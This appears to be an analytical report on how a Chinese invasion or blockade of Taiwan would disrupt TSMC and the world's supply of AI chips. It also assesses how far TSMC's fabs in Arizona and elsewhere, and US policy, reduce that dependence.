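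*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) is the best-known public study of an invasion. For CSIS, they designed a wargame set in 2026 and ran it 24 times. Each turn simulated three and a half days, and most games simulated three to four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. Rules based on past battles and weapons data decided the outcome of each clash.

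In most games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. These victories depended on demanding assumptions: Taiwan resisted, American forces joined quickly and Japan let them fight from its bases. When Taiwan fought alone, China won.

The war games examined who would hold the island and did not model chip production. But Cancian and colleagues describe a Taiwan with a devastated economy even when China loses. A successful defence might therefore disrupt the supply of AI chips about as much as a defeat would for the first year or more.

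### Blockade

A blockade could stop every fab without damaging any of them, because Taiwan imports more than 97% of its energy. Taipei Times (2026) reports that natural gas provides about 43% of Taiwan's electricity and coal about 35%. Gas stocks early in 2026 would have lasted 10 or 11 days, and coal stocks would last about seven weeks. Without both fuels, Taiwan would have about 22% of its normal electricity supply.

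That simple subtraction comes close to the result of a much more detailed model. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), by the team behind the invasion study, ran 26 games of a blockade set in 2028. The players gave orders week by week for up to 20 weeks, and the model calculated which ships were available, which got through and how much electricity Taiwan could produce. In most games the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate, from coast guard officers boarding merchant ships to strikes on Japan and mainland China. In five games the players decided this themselves. Some found a way to limit the violence, while others fought a large war.

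In the team's baseline calculation, nothing reached Taiwan, and electricity fell to 20% of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level. With bigger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan still had 80% of its electricity in week eight.

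Convoys could also change the result. In one game that CSIS described, China attacked ships offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted cargoes from Japan. Electricity fell to 35% but recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks. Over a hundred merchant ships sank during the game.

Taiwan's government would have to ration power long before week nine. It would have to choose between the armed forces, homes and advanced manufacturing, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. TSMC used roughly 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023. If the island had only 20% of its usual electricity left, running TSMC's fabs normally would take two-fifths of it, and hospitals and water pumps would need that power too. The government might try to protect TSMC for the first few weeks, but keeping it running through a long blockade looks implausible.

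TSMC's customers usually receive their chips by air, so a full blockade would cut them off on the first day, even if the fabs still had power. A partial blockade could be more useful to Beijing. Bloomberg Economics describes a customs regime in which Chinese patrols inspect selected ships and make aircraft declare their cargo or land in China first. China could present this as law enforcement. Without occupying any fabs, it might also be able to decide which countries receive Taiwan's chips, much as the United States does now through export controls.

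Taiwan's recent earthquake and drought are a poor guide to how a conflict would affect TSMC. The earthquake of 3 April 2024 was the island's strongest in 25 years. TSMC evacuated some fabs, but had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and put its losses at about NT$3 billion ($92 million). In the 2021 drought, the worst in half a century, the government cut off water to farmland and TSMC trucked water in. In both cases the rest of Taiwan was working and foreign suppliers could send whatever was missing. A blockade would remove that help. Bloomberg Economics expects that restarting exports could take months if fabs had stood idle.

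### Taking the fabs intact

Even if Taiwan surrendered under pressure and China took over TSMC without a shot, China might not be able to run the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them "non-operable" because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and help with faults (Taipei Times, 2022).

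Liu had an interest in saying so, but the supply chain supports his claim. ASML's engineers service the EUV machines, and no Chinese company can replace them. Bloomberg News reported in May 2024 that ASML could also disable the machines remotely and had told Dutch officials so. A remote shutdown would stop the leading-edge lines immediately, but even without one they would fail as parts wore out and chemicals ran low. The older lines would be easier to keep running because Chinese companies can supply more of what they need.

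Staffing would be another obstacle, because some of TSMC's engineers would leave if they could, and those who stayed could not easily make up for missing suppliers. Bloomberg Economics thinks Washington could also extend its export controls to Taiwan after a takeover. Taiwan's fabs would then face the same restrictions as SMIC's.

This reasoning is least secure for a peaceful takeover. Baker Institute (2024) discusses that case under the name "Silicon Škoda Works", after the Czech arms maker that Germany took over intact in 1939 and used throughout the war. The parallel is loose because Škoda did not rely on Germany's enemies for parts. But foreign governments would also be desperate for chips, and might agree to keep supplying the fabs in return for a share of the output. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay that its author calls mostly speculation,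 raises the related risk that the United States might loosen export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, to end a crisis.

### What the economic estimates include

Fortune (2023) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a blockade would cost the world economy $2 trillion. Bloomberg Economics produced the more famous figure of $10 trillion for a war in January 2024 and raised it slightly, to $10.6 trillion, in February 2026. Its updated estimates of lost GDP in the first year are:

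| | War between the US and China | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The blockade figure is equivalent to about $5.9 trillion, nearly three times Rhodium's. The gap shows how much these estimates depend on what each model counts. Bloomberg Economics adds up damage from missing chips, disrupted trade and falling markets. It assumes that factories that use chips cut production in line with the shortage, since a car missing even one chip can't be sold. For a war, it also assumes that all US-China trade stops and that fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP, more than twice China's loss.

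Several of these choices make the totals too high or too low. The model runs both scenarios for a full year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last a few months and expects a blockade to end much sooner. Chip stockpiles would also reduce the losses. But the estimates leave out China's likely ban on critical mineral exports, and the market shock may be too mild given how much investors have bet on AI. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the world's loss in a war would exceed 15%.

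The estimates of Taiwan's own losses need particular care. The 40% loss in a war is an assumption taken from other modern conflicts. The 12.5% loss in a blockade is hard to reconcile with the CSIS baseline, in which nothing gets in and all manufacturing stops within nine weeks. Bloomberg Economics does not include energy in the damage it models, so a complete blockade lasting a year would almost certainly cost Taiwan far more than 12.5%.

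### A year without new AI chips

The effect of a conflict on AI would depend on how quickly companies could add computing power, which GDP does little to measure. In its *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate.

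Suppose that sales stop for *h* months when the stock would otherwise have doubled every *d* months. At the end, the world has this fraction of the computing power it would have had:

2^(−h/d)

For a one-year halt and a nine-month doubling time, that is 2^(−12/9), or about 40%. A six-month halt would leave 63%. Epoch's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, or doubling about every seven months, would give 30% after a one-year halt. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which would give 33%.

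Existing chips would keep running, so AI services would not shut down. But companies would have to divide a fixed supply between serving customers and training new models, when they had planned for two or three times as much. Better software would let them get more from the same hardware. The shortfall would be larger in the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on raw computing power. Epoch finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, so at that rate a one-year halt would leave companies with only 22% of what they had expected.

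The sum leaves out some chips that would still become available during a halt. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are delivered, and some of those have not yet been installed in a data centre. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's fabs abroad would also keep producing what they could. Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts at about 6% of the world total in 2025, come mostly from a separate supply chain. The sum also assumes that deliveries would resume as soon as the halt ended. Even a fab that restarted the day a blockade ended would deliver no new chips for about three months, so a nine-month blockade could easily mean a year without chips from Taiwan.

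A longer halt would do much more damage. The essay on Taiwan war timelines cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor production could stay at early-2000s levels for 15 years. After 20 months without new chips, the stock would be about 21% of what was expected.

If China stopped TSMC, the American lead in AI computing power would stop growing but would not disappear. In *AI chips*, Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A war would also cut off some of China's supply, because smuggled chips made up roughly a third of its total at the end of 2025. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year from 2026, it would need until 2030 to produce as much computing power as Nvidia was due to ship in 2026 alone. China would gain on the United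 States only if the halt lasted for years and the war left Chinese fabs undamaged.

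## Do factories abroad reduce the dependence on Taiwan?

TSMC's factories abroad have begun to reduce the world's reliance on fabs in Taiwan. So far they have done little to reduce its reliance on Taiwanese research and packaging, and nothing to reduce its reliance on TSMC itself. A blockade would still hold up dies made in America if they had to be packaged in Taiwan, and a flaw in a TSMC process would hurt customers wherever their chips were made.

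### Arizona since 2020

In 2020 TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American fab and committed $12 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*). TSMC planned to process 20,000 wafers a month there. By April 2024 the plan had grown to three fabs and $65 billion. In March 2025, at the White House with Donald Trump, Wei pledged another $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. A further $100 billion in July 2026 brought the total to $265 billion.

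That total is now in dispute. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion and Trump announced a total of $365 billion. TSMC then said Wei had meant the July pledge, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), but a White House official stood by the higher figure. Even the lower total equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide investment at the 2026 rate. Asked in July for a timetable, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand.

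The US government is covering part of the cost under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department completed an award to TSMC of up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The department pays the grants in instalments as TSMC reaches construction and production milestones. TSMC agreed to share some of any profits that greatly exceed its projections and, with exceptions, not to buy back shares for five years. For ten years, the Act also limits how far recipients can expand advanced chipmaking in China.

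A tax credit could be worth much more. Congress raised it in 2025 to 35% of the cost of qualifying fabs and equipment, or up to $35 billion on an investment of $100 billion. To qualify, companies must still start construction by the end of 2026, which may help explain the December groundbreaking.

Only one of the five fabs is producing chips. A16 is an improved version of the 2nm generation. The table draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the October earnings call.

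| Arizona fab | Process | Latest stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3nm | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2nm and A16 | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2nm and A16 | Site preparation in July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth | Not specified | Groundbreaking in December 2026 | No date |

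### What it costs to make chips there

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, was the best-known sceptic. In a 2022 interview with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he called the American effort to make more chips at home an "expensive exercise in futility". Based on TSMC's long experience at an older plant near Portland, he said chips cost about 50% more to make in the United States. He also said America lacked the necessary manufacturing talent.

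Early events in Phoenix seemed to support his view. In 2023 TSMC postponed the first fab's opening from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the machines. It asked for visas for several hundred technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions accused it of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour, and the two sides reached an agreement that December.

In 2024 current and former employees sued TSMC in a federal court in California. They alleged that it favoured Taiwanese and other East Asian staff and excluded others by holding business discussions in Mandarin. TSMC did not comment on the case, but said it hires and promotes without regard to race, nationality or sex.

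Production has gone better than construction did. The fab started volume production in late 2024, ahead of the revised date. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that the share of working chips in early production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost her company 5% to 20% more than chips from Taiwan, well below Chang's figure of 50%. Chen reports that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026.

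TSMC still earns lower margins abroad. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points over the next several years, as more American fabs start up, according to 张. On the roughly $176 billion of revenue that TSMC expects in 2026, three to four points would come to $5.3 billion to $7 billion a year. The entire CHIPS Act grant would cover about one year of that. TSMC can afford it, and its customers are in no position to refuse a modest surcharge. Chang was right that American production would be expensive, but it is hard to call a profitable fab with good yields futile.

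### How much capacity will be abroad

TSMC currently makes all of its most advanced chips (3nm and 2nm) in Taiwan. That will not change until its second Arizona fab starts production in 2027, almost five years after 3nm production began in Taiwan.

As a rough estimate, between 10% and 20% of TSMC's leading-edge and packaging capacity seems likely to be overseas in 2030. TSMC plans 13 new plants of these kinds in Taiwan, and 张 puts the number planned abroad at five or six, which would place between 28% and 32% of the new plants overseas. But all of today's 3nm and 2nm fabs are in Taiwan. If they are equivalent to about ten of the new plants, the overseas share of the total falls to between 18% and 21%. The estimate is lower because that calculation assumes every plant is the same size and opens by 2030, and several of the Arizona fabs have no opening date.

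Higher figures usually refer to a later date or include other companies. Wei said in April 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below once the company completed its plan, then worth $165 billion. He gave no completion date. A 2024 forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group put the US share of world capacity below 10nm at 28% in 2032, but that share included Intel and Samsung.

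Fabs in Japan and Germany will add less to the supply of AI chips. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, makes older types of chip, and the company is expanding it to produce image sensors. The second is due to start making 3nm chips in 2028. These could include AI processors, but Japan might be drawn into a war over Taiwan. The fab under construction in Dresden will make older types of chip for cars and industry.

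A small share of TSMC's capacity could still matter a lot for AI, because accelerators need few wafers. At the 20,000 wafers a month that TSMC planned in 2020, the first Arizona fab would process 240,000 a year. A million of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs take about 40,000 wafers, so the fab could make the processor dies for six million GPUs a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about that many accelerators in 2026.

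In practice, phones and watches take much of that output. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. If the chips averaged 100 mm², about the size of a phone processor, and 90% of them worked, making them would take about 174,000 wafers, or nearly three-quarters of the fab's planned capacity. The true figure is probably lower because watch chips are smaller. In an emergency, the US government could press TSMC to make accelerators instead of phone chips. Until the second fab opens, the accelerators would have to be Blackwells or other 4nm designs.

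### Where an Arizona die goes next

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Phoenix. The dies on such a wafer still need CoWoS packaging, which TSMC does in Taiwan. A die made in Arizona can therefore be shipped to Taiwan, joined to its memory there, and shipped back inside a server. A blockade would stop these shipments, so Arizona would still produce processor dies, but few of them could become accelerators.

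Two projects near Phoenix are meant to close this gap. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a $7 billion campus in suburban Peoria in October 2025 and expects to start production in early 2028. TSMC agreed in 2024 to buy packaging services from Amkor there, including CoWoS. TSMC has also begun early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona, but it did not say in its December announcement when the plant would open or which chips it would handle, according to GeekRadar.

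Until then, Intel is a possible alternative to packaging in Taiwan. It already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and can join dies from other manufacturers. But a package has to match the design of its dies, so Nvidia could not redirect finished Blackwell dies to Intel during a crisis. It would have to prepare a version of the chip suited to Intel's packaging in advance.

Even if accelerators were packaged in Arizona, their memory could still depend on Taiwan. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to stack high-bandwidth memory, but plans to keep making the memory dies in South Korea. In the newest generation, HBM4, the bottom die of each SK Hynix stack is a logic chip that TSMC makes. An accelerator whose processor was made and packaged in Arizona could therefore still have a Taiwanese chip beneath every stack of memory. Samsung and Micron make their own bottom dies for HBM4, so Nvidia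 could avoid this problem if those two companies had enough memory to sell.

### What Taiwan keeps at home

TSMC develops each new process in Hsinchu, then copies it to other fabs and sends engineers to help. The New York Times reported in 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. If a war cut Phoenix off from Taiwan, the fab could probably keep making 4nm chips, because its machines come from America, Europe and Japan. However, it would have less help when something went wrong, and it would not receive the next process. The research centre planned for Arizona may eventually change this, but TSMC has said that its core research will stay in Taiwan.

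Taiwan's government wants to keep TSMC's most advanced chipmaking in Taiwan. TSMC needs official approval for large investments abroad, and for years officials expected its overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those at home. In late 2025 they described a stricter rule that would keep overseas fabs two generations behind.

The rule has barely delayed production in Arizona so far, because building and equipping the fabs there has taken so long anyway. It may cause a longer delay for A14, the generation after 2nm. TSMC plans volume production of A14 for 2028 and lists it among the processes it eventually expects to use in Phoenix. AMD has said it intends to buy A14 chips made there. Under a two-generation rule, TSMC would first need two newer generations in production in Taiwan. Since new generations now take two or three years each, that would push A14 in Arizona into the 2030s.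 The wait could be much shorter if officials count improved versions such as A16 as generations of their own.

Taiwan also uses the courts to protect its lead. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees with stealing secrets of its 2nm process. They sought a 14-year sentence for one of them, who had moved to the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron and allegedly wanted the information to help it win orders for TSMC's 2nm lines. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president, after he joined Intel, which denied receiving any TSMC secrets.

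Taiwan treats TSMC's trade secrets as a matter of national security, which makes sense for a government that regards the company's knowledge as part of its protection. But this secrecy makes it harder for other countries to prepare for the loss of Taiwan's chip production.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government has pushed in the opposite direction, mostly with tariffs. In August 2025 Trump said he would impose a tariff of about 100% on imported chips but exempt companies that were building in the United States. Under the trade terms that the two governments announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in America, and Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. The terms also let a company that is building an American fab import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special chip tariffs. Once the fab is finished,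 the allowance drops to 1.5 times its capacity.

Under these terms, a company building a fab designed for 20,000 wafers a month can import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance it has to start another fab, so the terms reward continual building. But they are also based on the assumption that most of the chips will keep coming from Taiwan for years.

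In January 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, stated a more ambitious aim of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. If the overseas share of leading-edge capacity reaches only 10% to 20% around 2030, she will have been right, at least for this decade.

Tariffs may help explain TSMC's pledges, but its customers also want American capacity, and demand is so strong that TSMC would need new fabs somewhere anyway. Wei attributed the July pledge to demand from leading American customers. TSMC has an interest in crediting customer demand, as Trump does in crediting his tariffs, and it is unclear from the public record how much each contributed.

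### Relying on one company

TSMC's factories abroad do not make AI companies less dependent on TSMC. If its American fabs succeed, AI companies may depend on it more, because customers who want chips made in America will have less reason to try Samsung's new fab in Texas or Intel's in Arizona.

For a while in 2025, Washington seemed to want TSMC to help solve Intel's problems. Reuters reported in March that TSMC had proposed a joint venture to run Intel's factories and had invited Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to take stakes. The Information reported in April that Intel and TSMC had reached a preliminary agreement that would give TSMC 20% of the venture. Two weeks later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was not discussing a joint venture or a technology licence with anyone. Such a venture might have strengthened Intel's factories, but if they had come to rely on TSMC's methods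 and managers, TSMC would have had one fewer independent competitor.

TSMC's possible expansion into Texas would likewise add a site under the same management. The company has applied for tax relief on a $22.6 billion campus in Brazos County, near College Station. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that production would start in 2031 and that the filing includes a workshop for making masks. The state comptroller supports the application, and the local school board's public hearing is set for 10 December (KXXV, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*, 2026). The board has a say because the plan would save TSMC an estimated $354.1 million in school taxes (GeekRadar, *Why a Texas school district has a say*, 2026). TSMC says it has not made a final decision.

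Terafab, in neighbouring Grimes County, could be more important. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla want to make, package and test processors and memory there so that they depend less on outside suppliers. *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures 100% property tax exemption* (Uko, 2026) puts the planned cost at $55 billion.

Whether Terafab makes Musk's companies more independent will depend on who runs it. In early October 2026 Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX would build and operate the plant themselves and that TSMC could at most rent part of it. Wei replied two weeks later that TSMC would have to run any fab it took part in. By November Musk was reconsidering and might offer TSMC a larger role, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作，运营权成谈判焦点* (2026), a Chinese report citing supply-chain sources. The two sides had not yet agreed on ownership, investment or who would do what.

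Terafab could become an alternative to TSMC if Musk's companies ran it with their own process, or with help from Intel, which has also joined the project. If TSMC ran it, Musk would get more chips made in Texas but would still depend on the same manufacturer. Running it without TSMC would be much harder. Musk wants a first test chip by mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, far sooner than Wei's timetable for a new node. Musk calls the schedule very aggressive, and the project still has to obtain advanced lithography machines.
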